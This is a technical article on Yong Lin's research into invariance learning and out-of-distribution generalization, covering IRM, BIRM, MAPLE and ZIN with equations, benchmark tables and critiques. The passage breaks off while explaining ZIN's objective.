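# Yong Lin's research on invariance learning and out-of-distribution robustness

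## Distribution shift, invariant features and Yong Lin's research programme

Yong Lin is a machine-learning researcher whose doctoral work, under Tong Zhang at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, examined why models that do well on data resembling their training data often do badly on data that differ. Researchers call this difference distribution shift, and good performance despite it out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization. Between 2021 and 2024, Lin and various co-authors studied a popular remedy, training a model to use only input features whose relation to the correct answer stays the same when conditions change. They found that this remedy tends to fail in large neural networks and proposed repairs. They also proved that it cannot work from pooled data alone, without further information or assumptions. Lin's later work explored a different approach, in which a model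 can become robust by using many unreliable features at once.

### Cows on sand

The standard illustration is a cow on a beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-recognition service. The service labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but its top five labels for a cow by the sea included "water", "beach" and "seashore" and not "cow".

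Beery and her co-authors also measured the effect with camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras fixed in one spot. They used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, training a classifier on images from ten locations and testing it at those ten and at nine new ones. The region and the animals were the same throughout. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping each image to the animal, which removed most of the scenery, lowered these rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at the new locations was still more than double the rate at the familiar ones.

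Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, give the problem a formal statement. Training examples are pairs of an input $X$ and a label $Y$ from a distribution $P_{tr}(X,Y)$. The model then meets a different distribution $P_{te}(X,Y)$, which nobody knows at training time. (If the engineer already has some data from the new setting, the problem is an easier one called domain adaptation.)

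*A Survey of Machine Learning Under Distributional Shift* (Lin, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of distribution shift. In a marginal shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. For example, more of the photographs may be taken at night, but those showing cows are still labelled as cows. In a conditional shift, the relation between some feature and the label changes, as when green surroundings no longer go with cows. The work on invariance deals with conditional shift.

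The idea behind Lin's work on invariance learning comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Suppose that cow photographs from one country show pasture 80% of the time and those from another country 90% of the time. Each country is an environment, meaning a subset of the data collected under one set of conditions, and the record of which environment each example came from is the environment partition. Pasture is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label varies between environments. The shape of the animal is an invariant feature because its relation to the label is the same in both. Arjovsky and his colleagues point out that the common practice of pooling and shuffling data destroys the evidence needed to distinguish the two kinds of feature.

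The literature has no single definition of an invariant feature. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) take it to be a direct cause of the label, because the label's probability given its direct causes stays the same under any intervention that doesn't change how those causes produce the label. Its probability given some other variable may change.

A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues makes this concrete. Let

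$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0,1),$$

so that $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect of it. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. A regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. A regression on both variables gives $X_1$ a coefficient of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ a coefficient of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which comes to 0.91 for $X_2$ in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. Least squares thus puts nearly all its weight on the effect, which is a copy of $Y$ with a little noise on it and in training a far better predictor than the cause. But the weight drifts with the environment, and if some later environment fixes $X_2$ at a million, the prediction is off by about as much. The rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ survives.

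### ERM, IRM and IRMv1

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimization (ERM). It chooses the model $f$ with the lowest average loss on the pooled training data,

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from the true label. Nothing in this formula distinguishes a correlation that will last from one that won't.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) adds the missing distinction. It splits the model into a feature extractor with parameters $u$, which turns a raw input into features, and a classifier with parameters $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. Write $R^e(w,u)$ for the loss in environment $e$. In the notation of Lin, Dong and colleagues, in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, the objective is

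$$\min_{w,u} \sum_{e} R^e(w,u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w_e} R^e(w_e,u) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

The problem has two levels because each constraint is itself an optimisation problem. The goal is to find features for which a single classifier is optimal in every environment. Features that encode the pasture do not meet this condition. The best classifier for the first country would give green less weight than the best classifier for the second, so no single $w$ is optimal in both.

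Nested problems of this sort are hard to solve for a neural network, so Arjovsky and his co-authors proposed a practical version, IRMv1:

$$\min_{w,u} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(w,u) + \lambda \,\big\|\nabla_w R^e(w,u)\big\|^2 \Big].$$

The gradient $\nabla_w R^e$ measures how quickly the loss in environment $e$ would change if one adjusted the classifier for that environment alone. Where the classifier is already optimal the gradient is zero. Its squared size therefore serves as an invariance penalty, a term meant to be positive when the model uses spurious features, and the number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. (The original version fixes the classifier at the number 1.0 and leaves all the learning to the feature extractor.)

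Arjovsky and his co-authors proved that, under IRM, invariance across the training environments extends to all environments, but only for linear models and when the training environments are numerous and varied enough. With $d$ input dimensions and a representation of rank $r$ (the number of independent directions it keeps), the theorem requires about $d - r + d/r$ environments, which is seven for ten inputs and a rank of five. The environments must also differ in distribution, so two random halves of one dataset would not count as two. Arjovsky and his co-authors could not prove a comparable result for non-linear models, which include practically all modern neural networks, and left it to future work. For those models they relied on experiments, in which two environments were often enough.

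### The coloured digits

The best known of those experiments recurs through Lin's papers under the name CMNIST. Arjovsky and his co-authors built it from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped each label with probability 25%. Finally they coloured each image red or green according to the flipped label, with an error rate that depends on the environment. Shape therefore comes before the label and colour after it, as with $X_1$ and $X_2$ above. The rates at which each feature agrees with the label are these:

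| Feature | First training environment | Second training environment | Training data pooled | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |

ERM minimises error on the pooled column, where a rule that follows colour is right (80 + 90)/2 = 85% of the time and a rule that follows shape 75%, so it selects colour. Using both features does not change the outcome. Shape and colour point to different labels on 32.5% of the training images, and on those colour is right nearly twice as often as shape (21.25% of all images against 11.25%), so the most accurate rule always follows colour. At test time that rule is right on only 10% of images, whereas random guessing would be right on 50% and the shape rule on 75%.

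Real networks come close to these calculated accuracies. Using ERM, Arjovsky and colleagues measured 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. Lin and colleagues measured 86.4% and 14.5% in their own run for the *ZIN* paper. Both training figures are slightly above 85%, the highest accuracy that shape and colour together allow, which suggests that the networks had also begun to fit the noise in individual images. IRM scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. A network that saw the digits only in grey, and so could not use colour, reached 73.0% in the test.

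A hand calculation also shows that the IRMv1 penalty separates invariant from spurious features here, but only weakly, so it needs a large weight $\lambda$. A classifier that uses only colour and gives 85% probability to the label that the colour indicates is overconfident by five points in the first environment and underconfident by five in the second. With the scalar version of the penalty and cross-entropy loss, the gradients are about +0.087 and −0.087, and their squares add up to 0.015. For a shape classifier that gives 75% probability to the label that the shape indicates, both gradients are exactly zero. But the colour classifier has the lower loss, 0.42 per environment against 0.56, a difference of 0.28 over the two environments. So $\lambda$ has to exceed roughly 19 before the IRMv1 objective ranks the shape classifier above this colour classifier.

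CMNIST is an artificial dataset with one invariant feature and one spurious feature whose correlation with the label almost completely reverses between training and test. It is useful because researchers know which feature a model should rely on, but success on it is weak evidence that a method will work on photographs or medical records.

### The programme and its authors

Lin joined Alibaba as a machine-learning engineer in 2017 and began his doctorate in 2020. He has said that the job showed him both what deep models can do and how unstable they are in industrial settings. His two examples of OOD generalization are a self-driving system trained on city roads that must cope with country roads, and a diagnostic system built on one hospital's data that must give reliable predictions for another hospital's patients.

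The first result came from a workshop paper at the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization on Deep Models* (Lin, Lian and Zhang, 2021) tested whether IRM and its variants work on networks of realistic size. The researchers joined ordinary photographs to handwritten digits, making the photograph the invariant feature and the digit the spurious one, and trained two standard image networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50. With two training environments, IRMv1 reached 70.8% test accuracy on the smaller network but only 43.3% on the larger, not far above plain ERM's 38.1%. The 43.3% figure had a spread of 12.5 points between runs, and with four environments the two networks scored about the same (53.6% and 51.8%). One form of a rival method, InvRat, did better on the larger network than on the smaller. The study gave reason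 to suspect that IRM works less well on larger networks, but did not show that this is true of every method in the family.

Three 2022 papers followed up on this suspicion and extended it. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (BIRM), to which Lin and Hanze Dong contributed equally, with Hao Wang and Lin's supervisor, Tong Zhang, as co-authors, attributes the problem to overfitting and computes the penalty from a distribution over classifiers instead of a single one. In *Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning*, Xiao Zhou, Lin, Renjie Pi and colleagues address the same problem with MAPLE, a method that learns how much weight to give each training example. Zhou, Lin and Pi contributed equally. *ZIN*, by Lin, Lu Tan, Shengyu Zhu and Peng Cui, covers what can be done when nobody has recorded the environments.

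Lin's research changed direction the following year with *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (September 2023), on which Lin, Lu Tan and Yifan Hao were equal first contributors. In the doctoral thesis *Learning under distributional shift*, Lin discusses this work alongside the earlier papers and openly acknowledges the tension. By the theory behind IRM, a model that relies on spurious features should fail, yet practitioners were getting some of their best OOD results from ensembles (combinations of several models) whose members all rely on such features. The university's notice gives the thesis defence date as 1 December 2023.

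Lin has since moved on to language models. Danqi Chen's *Lab* page lists him as a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton from 2024 to 2025, then at Thinking Machines Lab and now at Meta TBD. ML Anthology's *Lin, Yong* page includes Goedel-Prover-V2, a system that writes formal mathematical proofs, among his 2026 papers.

There are three positions to examine in the work on distribution shift. The first is that invariance learning fails in large networks because they memorise their training data, and that estimating the penalty better or weighting the examples better can fix this. The second is that nobody can identify the invariant features from pooled data alone, so whoever trains the model has to supply information about the environments or an assumption that replaces it. The third is that a model need not discard spurious features if it uses so many different ones that the failure of a few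 does little harm.

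## Why invariance learning fails in large networks, and two proposed repairs

A large neural network can fit its training data perfectly, including any wrong labels. In the BIRM paper, Lin and colleagues prove in a few lines that IRM gives no protection against spurious features once this happens.

### The penalty vanishes when the network memorises

The loss $R^e(w,u)$ is the negative log likelihood of the labels in environment $e$, so it can't go below zero. Suppose that the training set is finite and the network is large enough to fit all of it, so that some parameters $(\bar w, \bar u)$ give zero loss in every environment. Then

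$$R^e(\bar w,\bar u) = 0 \le R^e(w,\bar u) \quad \text{for every } w \text{ and every } e.$$

The classifier $\bar w$ is therefore optimal in every environment, as IRM requires. The total loss is also zero, the lowest possible value. So every network that memorises its data solves the IRM problem, whether it relies on shape, colour or accidental details of single images.

IRMv1 and two popular variants, REx and InvRat, fail in the same way. IRMv1 penalises the gradient of the loss, which is zero when a smooth loss is at its minimum. REx penalises the variance of the loss between environments, which is zero here because all the losses are equal. InvRat penalises the gap between the loss of the shared classifier and the loss of a classifier fitted to one environment. This gap is also zero, because the shared classifier's loss is already zero and a fitted classifier cannot lower it.

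In practice the loss only approaches zero, but this hardly matters. On the coloured digits, for example, a network might give every training label, including the noisy ones, a probability of 99.995% (a log-odds score of 10). With the scalar version of the penalty, the gradient in each environment is then $10/(1+e^{10})$, or about 0.00045, and the two squares add up to roughly 0.0000004. Even at $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the value used in the BIRM experiments, the IRMv1 objective is about 0.004, compared with 1.12 for the shape classifier that IRM is supposed to select.

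Lin and colleagues trained small fully connected networks by ERM on 10,000 or 20,000 coloured digits. They computed the REx penalty during training without adding it to the loss. They also swapped the colour of each test image and counted how often the predicted label changed. The penalty rose as the networks learned to use colour, then fell to zero as they memorised the data. At that point, 60–70% of predictions still changed with the colour. The penalty reached zero sooner in wider networks and with less data. When the researchers trained with the IRMv1, REx and InvRat penalties, these also fell to zero, and 20–40% of predictions still depended on colour.

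The proof shows that memorising networks count as solutions, but not which of them training will reach, and a network could memorise its data and still classify new images by shape. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, close much of this gap for linear classifiers. Their data come from two environments and have far more dimensions than examples. One direction in the data has a stable link to the label, and a second, spurious direction has a link that differs between the environments. They prove that, for suitable signal strengths, any learning rule that separates the training data with a positive margin will, with 99% probability, have an error of at least one half in the worst environment. An invariant classifier that separates the data exists, but no algorithm can distinguish it from the others that do.

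Wald and colleagues also propose a two-stage repair. They train a separate classifier for each of the two environments on half of the data, then use the other half to choose how to combine the classifiers, subject to an invariance constraint. The second stage fits only two numbers, too few to memorise the data. In simulations with 900 examples, IRMv1 beat ERM in low dimensions and matched it in high dimensions, while the two-stage method stayed robust. These results support the diagnosis well, though only in a linear model.

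### BIRM: a distribution over classifiers

BIRM replaces IRM's single classifier $w$ with probability distributions over classifiers. One distribution, $q_u(w)$, reflects the pooled data. Another, $q_u^e(w^e)$, reflects environment $e$ alone. Both are approximations to what statisticians call a posterior, the range of parameter values that remain plausible after seeing the data. The feature extractor then minimises

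$$\sum_e \mathbb{E}_{q_u}\big[R^e(w,u)\big] + \lambda \sum_e \Big( \mathbb{E}_{q_u}\big[R^e(w,u)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q_u^e}\big[R^e(w^e,u)\big] \Big).$$

The term in brackets is the penalty. It measures how much better an environment's own classifiers fit its data than the pooled classifiers do, in expected log likelihood. If the features are invariant, the two distributions over classifiers converge as the data grow, and the gap closes. If the features encode colour, each environment's own classifiers still fit its data better, and a gap remains.

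Each round of training has four steps:

1. The feature extractor turns a batch from each environment into features, and the algorithm updates the pooled distribution.
2. It obtains each environment's distribution by moving the pooled mean one gradient step on that environment's data. This one-step adaptation avoids fitting a new distribution from scratch every time.
3. It draws sample classifiers from both distributions using the same random noise. With separate noise, the error in the estimated penalty would not shrink as the data grow, and late in training it would swamp a penalty that is close to zero. With shared noise most of the error cancels in the subtraction.
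4. It updates the feature extractor to lower the objective.

With 20,000 digits, this procedure reached 67.02% test accuracy. Using separate noise lowered accuracy to 63.86%, and replacing the distributions with a single classifier lowered it to 57.26%. Fitting each environment's distribution in full improved accuracy by only 0.3 points over the one-step shortcut.

Lin and colleagues justify the method on the grounds that Bayesian estimates generally resist overfitting, but they don't prove that the penalty stays positive when a network memorises. A hand calculation suggests why it does. The simplest implementation fixes the mean of the classifier at 1.0 and treats its spread as a setting to tune. With a spread of 0.5, about one sampled classifier in 44 is negative, which reverses all its predictions and makes the memorising network above confidently wrong on every training example. The average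 gradient rises from 0.00045 to about 0.3, and the BIRM penalty is about 0.05 per environment. The network can't remove this penalty by rescaling its features without giving up its confident fit. Rescaling does remove the penalty for a shape classifier, because it misclassifies a quarter of the images in both environments, so the same scale makes a mean of 1.0 optimal in both.

The test results on the coloured digits follow this pattern. The oracle is ERM trained on digits without the colour cue.

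| Training examples | ERM | IRMv1 | REx | BIRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10.80% | 67.45% | 69.12% | 69.97% | 72.45% |
| 20,000 | 13.58% | 58.67% | 63.35% | 67.02% | 69.45% |
| 10,000 | 18.20% | 35.60% | 43.17% | 66.40% | 66.99% |
| 5,000 | 21.04% | 26.19% | 32.55% | 60.01% | 64.15% |

BIRM has little advantage on the full dataset, and its lead comes from small datasets and wide networks. With 10,000 examples, widening the hidden layers from 64 to 1,024 units cut REx's accuracy from 55.2% to 32.4%, but BIRM's only from 67.4% to 63.5%.

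If overfitting is the problem, ordinary remedies for it should also help. Using IRMv1 with 10,000 examples, Lin and colleagues tried weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters towards zero, and early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted all the training data.

| Method | Weight decay | Early stopping | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 0 | no | 95.21% | 21.84% |
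| IRMv1 | 0.001 | no | 86.39% | 35.60% |
| IRMv1 | 0.001 | yes | 84.20% | 41.92% |
| IRMv1 | 0.01 | no | 65.29% | 49.78% |
| IRMv1 | 0.01 | yes | 63.61% | 50.69% |
| IRMv1 | 0.1 | no | 50.47% | 50.44% |
| BIRM | 0.001 | no | 66.67% | 66.40% |

Test accuracy is higher in runs with less memorising, as the diagnosis predicts. But even the best of these IRMv1 runs does no better than chance on the test set, although its training accuracy of 63.61% shows no sign of memorising. Preventing memorising is evidently not enough to make the network learn shape.

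Another experiment in the BIRM paper also suggests that BIRM helps with more than memorisation. It uses a linear model with four inputs, which is far too small to memorise the 500 to 5,000 noisy examples it is fitted to. When the number of examples fell from 5,000 to 500, the test error of IRMv1 rose from 2.15 to 13.75, while BIRM's rose from 1.82 to 3.86. Some of BIRM's advantage must therefore come from estimating the penalty more steadily when data are scarce, which is a related problem but not the one in the proof.

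An independent retest narrowed the gap further. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, noted that researchers usually trained IRM methods on all 50,000 digits at once instead of in small batches, and tested them at a single colour correlation. With batches of 1,024 and an average over 19 test correlations, IRMv1 scored 68.33% and BIRM 68.71%. On CifarMnist, a set of joined photographs and digits like the one in Lin's workshop paper, they scored 61.49% and 62.99%. The original BIRM experiments reported an eight-point gap on that dataset, 51.3% against 59.3%, but used a different test measure. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that nearly all IRM methods lose accuracy as the network widens, and found BIRM among the three least affected. Their digit comparison used the full dataset, so it did not test BIRM's large gains on small samples.

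### Failures that more data would not cure

IRM can fail even with unlimited data, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) assumes infinitely many examples from each environment. In its linear model, IRM recovers the right predictor only if there are more training environments than spurious dimensions. With fewer, the optimal solution relies on spurious features. The coloured digits, with two environments and one spurious colour, are a favourable case by this standard.

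For non-linear models, they construct a predictor that matches the ideal invariant one on almost all the training data and behaves like ERM elsewhere. The training examples where it behaves like ERM are exponentially rare. With 100 spurious dimensions and one natural choice of constants, these examples make up at most four in a million, so the penalty is close to zero. In a test environment far enough from the training ones, the predictor agrees with ERM on nearly every input, and if the spurious correlations reverse, it is wrong nearly every time.

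Lin and colleagues reply that this construction uses a special function that jumps at the edge of the region where the data lie, and that it is hard to verify whether real networks resemble it. The objection is reasonable, since neither proof shows what training will find, and memorisation is common in practice. But the construction means that even a method that prevented all memorisation would have no guarantee for non-linear models.

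Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that IRMv1 can also miss natural invariances in very simple problems and do worse than ERM, even when given the exact distributions. They attribute this to the gap between the full IRM problem and its practical linear form. They add that IRM is extremely fragile to sampling, which is consistent with the result of the four-input experiment.

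### MAPLE: weighting the examples

BIRM changes the penalty. MAPLE takes the penalty out of the network's training altogether. Each training example $i$ gets a weight $s_i \ge 0$, and the method runs two nested loops:

$$\min_{s} \; R_{\text{OOD}}\big(D_{\text{val}}, \theta^*(s)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(s) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big).$$

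The inner loop is ordinary training on the weighted examples. The outer loop evaluates the resulting network on held-out data $D_{\text{val}}$ with an OOD risk, such as the IRMv1 objective, and adjusts the weights to lower it. The algorithm approximates the direction of adjustment by differentiating through only the last step of inner training. It can also drop examples, which saves computing time.

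Zhou and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist, at least for linear models with unlimited data. With $z_c$ for the invariant feature and $z_s$ for the spurious one, the ideal weight is

$$s(x,y) = \frac{P(z_c,y)\,P(z_s)}{P(z_c,z_s,y)}.$$

On the pooled coloured digits, colour depends only on the label and agrees with it 85% of the time, so the formula reduces to $P(z_s)/P(z_s \mid y)$. The weight is 0.5/0.85, or about 0.59, where colour agrees with the label and 0.5/0.15, or about 3.33, where it does not. After weighting, the two groups each have half of the total weight. Colour then carries no information about the label, while shape still predicts it correctly 75% of the time. MAPLE has to search for such weights without information about which feature is spurious.

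On CifarMnist, the reported scores were 39.5% for ERM, 51.3% for IRMv1, 59.3% for BIRM and 82.9% for MAPLE with the IRMv1 objective in its outer loop, compared with 83.7% for the oracle. SparseIRM, another 2022 method from the same group, which keeps the network sparse during training, reached 63.9%.

Zhou and colleagues then replaced the IRM objective with a distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) objective, which trains for the worst case. They used CVaR, the average loss on the worst-predicted 20% of examples. They tested on Waterbirds, which places images of land and water birds on land or water backgrounds, and CelebA, photographs of celebrities in which hair colour is the label and gender the spurious feature. The score is accuracy on the worst group, such as blond men. The methods compared included GroupDRO, which directly minimises the worst group's loss and needs to know each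 training example's group, and Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a first network, gives extra weight to the examples it misclassified and trains again.

| Method | Group labels on training examples | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| CVaR DRO | no | 75.9% | 64.4% |
| JTT | no | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| MAPLE | no | 91.7% | 88.0% |
| GroupDRO | yes | 91.4% | 88.9% |

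MAPLE matches GroupDRO without using group labels on the training examples, but its small validation set did have them, according to the paper's appendix. The slides for the same work, *Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022), repeat this for Waterbirds. CVaR itself does not need the labels, so they were probably used to choose training settings.

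The most informative comparisons keep the objective the same. CVaR reached 75.9% on Waterbirds when applied directly and 91.7% in MAPLE's outer loop, and IRMv1 went from 51.3% to 82.9% on CifarMnist. However, MAPLE also evaluates its objective on held-out data, as Wald's two-stage method does. On CifarMnist, the MAPLE comparison reuses the IRMv1 and BIRM scores from the BIRM experiments, but MAPLE itself used ten times the weight decay of those experiments. The MAPLE paper has no experiment separating these influences from the effect of the sample weights.

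### What MAPLE's theorems establish

MAPLE's identification theorem states that, with unlimited data and a linear model, the method finds the best predictor that ignores spurious features. The theorem assumes, rather than proves, that this predictor has a lower OOD risk than any other, so it shows only that weighted training can reach it. Anything that undermines the IRM objective, including too few environments, therefore also affects MAPLE.

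The second theorem concerns finite data and is the basis for the claim that MAPLE is insensitive to network size. With probability $1-\delta$, the OOD risk of the chosen weighting exceeds the best achievable by any candidate weighting by at most

$$\epsilon + M\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|\mathcal W|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is now the number of validation examples, $|\mathcal W|$ the number of candidate weightings and $\epsilon$ the error left by an imperfect search. The constant $M$ is the range of the risk if the risk is an average of bounded losses.

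The bound depends on the number of possible weightings, not the number of network parameters. Suppose each training example can take one of just two weights, and a tenth of the data is held out for validation, as in the IRM experiments. With nine training examples for each validation example, there are $2^{9n}$ weightings, and the square root in the bound is about $\sqrt{18 \ln 2}$, or 3.5. A bound of $3.5M$ on a quantity that can't exceed $M$ is vacuous, and more data would not improve it. If there were only two weights to choose for the whole dataset, each with 100 possible values, 5,000 validation examples would give a useful bound of about $0.07M$. But sharing weights this way requires knowing which examples belong together, and MAPLE is meant to work without that information.

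Network size also affects the benchmark, which is the best risk that any weighting can achieve. If a network is large enough to fit every example regardless of the weights, all the weightings may produce much the same model, in which case the best of them will be no better than ERM.

### Do weights matter once a network fits everything?

Good evidence supports this. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton weighted one class over another by ratios of up to 256 to 1. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but for most ratios it faded until the networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. Xu, Ye and Ruan gave a formal account of the fading in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021). *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found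 the same pattern in classifiers that tell cats from dogs.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to weights that change during training, as GroupDRO's do. In a linear model with squared loss, every gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If there are more parameters than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, only one parameter setting reachable this way fits all the training data, so the weights change only the path to it. A similar result holds for very wide networks, and weight decay changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

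MAPLE's experiments fall outside these conditions. Its inner loop stops early, after 100 steps on the coloured digits and CifarMnist, three passes through the data on Waterbirds and one on CelebA, with weight decay of 0.01 or 0.1. Zhai and colleagues assume training without early stopping. Their convergence result also assumes that every weight stays above zero, whereas MAPLE can drop examples, which changes the training set. The high scores are therefore compatible with the theory, but they come from networks whose training stopped before the weights lost their effect. MAPLE's published algorithm trains the inner network to convergence. Zhai's results predict that doing so would bring MAPLE back to ERM if the network were large, weight decay were weak and no examples were dropped.

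## Whether invariant features can be found without knowing the environments

IRM, BIRM, and MAPLE when it uses the IRM objective all need the environment partition. Many datasets lack one because their creators merged several sources without recording where each example came from. In 2020 and 2021, several research groups proposed methods that use only the pooled inputs and labels. In the *ZIN* paper, Lin and colleagues prove that no such method can work in general, and argue that the proposed methods' successes depend on unstated or unverifiable assumptions about the spurious features.

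### Inferring environments from pooled data

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed EIIL, which has three steps:

1. Train a reference model by ERM.
2. Keep that model fixed and divide the examples between two environments so that the model's IRMv1 penalty is as large as possible.
3. Train a new model on the two environments with IRM or a similar method.

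If the reference model for the coloured digits uses only colour, one split that maximises the penalty puts the images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour is then always right in one and always wrong in the other, a much sharper contrast than in the original environments, where it is right 80% and 90% of the time. Creager and colleagues measured 68.4% test accuracy with EIIL, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments. On the Waterbirds photographs, training GroupDRO on the inferred environments raised worst-group accuracy to 78.7%, from 60.3% with ERM. With the true groups, GroupDRO reached 84.6%.

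EIIL needs a reference model that relies on the spurious feature. In a test on digit images, that feature was colour, which disagreed with the label on 15% of the training set. When far fewer than 15% of labels were flipped, shape predicted the label better than colour, so the ERM reference model learned shape and EIIL built environments that penalised shape. EIIL matched or beat IRM when more than 20% of labels were flipped, but failed below 10%, where plain ERM did well. With a hand-coded colour classifier as the reference model, EIIL did well at every noise level.

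Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, assume instead that the spurious feature is easier to learn and that networks learn it first. Their method, LfF, trains two networks together. The first uses a loss that favours examples it already fits well, and the second gives more weight to examples on which the first does badly. In one of their datasets, digit and colour agree on 99% of the training images. A network trained on these images to identify the digit scored 50.3% on balanced test images, compared with 96.4% when trained on unbiased data. A network trained to identify the colour lost almost no accuracy. LfF raised the digit score to 74.0%.

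*Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) introduces HRM, a method that does not use a fixed reference model. HRM groups examples by how the label relates to the features that it currently treats as unstable. It then looks for features that are stable across the groups and uses the remaining ones to form better groups. The method requires that the relation between the unstable features and the label differ markedly between the hidden sources. In one simulation, HRM had an average error of 0.449, compared with 0.510 for ERM and 0.456 for IRM with the true environments. HRM selects among the raw input variables, which suits tables better than images. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) extends it to neural-network features.

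### Two explanations of the same data

Lin and colleagues use a small counterexample to show why some such assumption is necessary. The example has two features, shape and colour, and two environments of equal size. The table shows how often each feature matches the label under two explanations of how the data arose.

| Explanation | Environment | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is invariant | 1 | 75% | 80% |
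| Shape is invariant | 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Colour is invariant | 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Colour is invariant | 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Either, pooled | both | 75% | 85% |

The first explanation is how the original coloured digits arose. Under the second, colour determines the label, with some noise, and the label determines shape. Under both, shape and colour both match the label in the pooled data with probability 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375. Only shape matches with probability 0.1125, only colour with probability 0.2125, and neither with probability 0.0375. The pooled distributions are identical, so no amount of pooled data can favour one explanation over the other. With the partition, one can tell which explanation is right by checking which column stays constant.

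Theorem 1 generalises the example. Let pooled data with distribution $P(X,Y)$ have invariant features $X_v$ and spurious features $X_s$. Then there is another process, with invariant features $X'_v \neq X_v$ that include some of the old spurious ones, that generates exactly the same $P(X,Y)$. With a single invariant feature, the proof swaps the roles. Any joint distribution factorises as

$$P(X_v,X_s,Y) = P(X_s)\,P(Y\mid X_s)\,P(X_v\mid Y,X_s),$$

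so one can draw the old spurious feature first, then the label from it, and the old invariant feature last. The proof deals only with the pooled distribution, but it is easy to add environments. Sorting the examples by the random noise in the last draw changes how $X_v$ relates to the label and leaves the relation between $X_s$ and the label alone.

The theorem places no restriction on how the data are generated. An assumption that rules out one of the competing explanations can make the invariant features identifiable again, but it is useful in practice only if it is true of the data.

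To test the counterexample on real networks, Lin and colleagues built MCOLOR, a version of the coloured digits in which colour is invariant and shape is spurious. In each test set, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time. The oracle below is ERM trained on the invariant feature alone.

| Method | Given the partition | Test accuracy, shape invariant | Test accuracy, colour invariant |
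|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Oracle | no | 72.1% | 85.0% |

A rule that follows shape would score 75% on the first test and 10% on the second, while a rule that follows colour would score 10% and 85%. On both datasets, EIIL performs close to the shape rule and ERM close to the colour rule, as expected, because the training data they receive is statistically identical each time. IRM, which is also given the environment partition, is the only one of the three methods that adapts to each dataset.

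### How ZIN uses auxiliary information

Many datasets record something about each example besides the input and the label, such as the time or place of collection. ZIN uses this auxiliary information, $Z$, to infer the environments. A function $\rho$ takes $Z$ and returns $K$ numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, which are the degrees to which the example belongs to each of $K$ environments. With $w$ for the classifier and $u$ for the feature extractor, as before, the objective is

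$$\min_{w,u}\;\max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\; R(w,u)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[R_{\rho^{(k)}}(w,u)-R_{\rho^{(k)}}(w_k,u)\Big].$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary loss, and $R_{\rho^{(k)}}$ is the loss with each example weighted by its membership in environment $k$. The bracketed term is the gap that InvRat penalises, here the gap in loss between the shared classifier and a classifier $w_k$ fitted to environment $k$ alone. The partition function is trained to maximise this invariance penalty, while the feature extractor and shared classifier are trained to minimise both the loss and the penalty.

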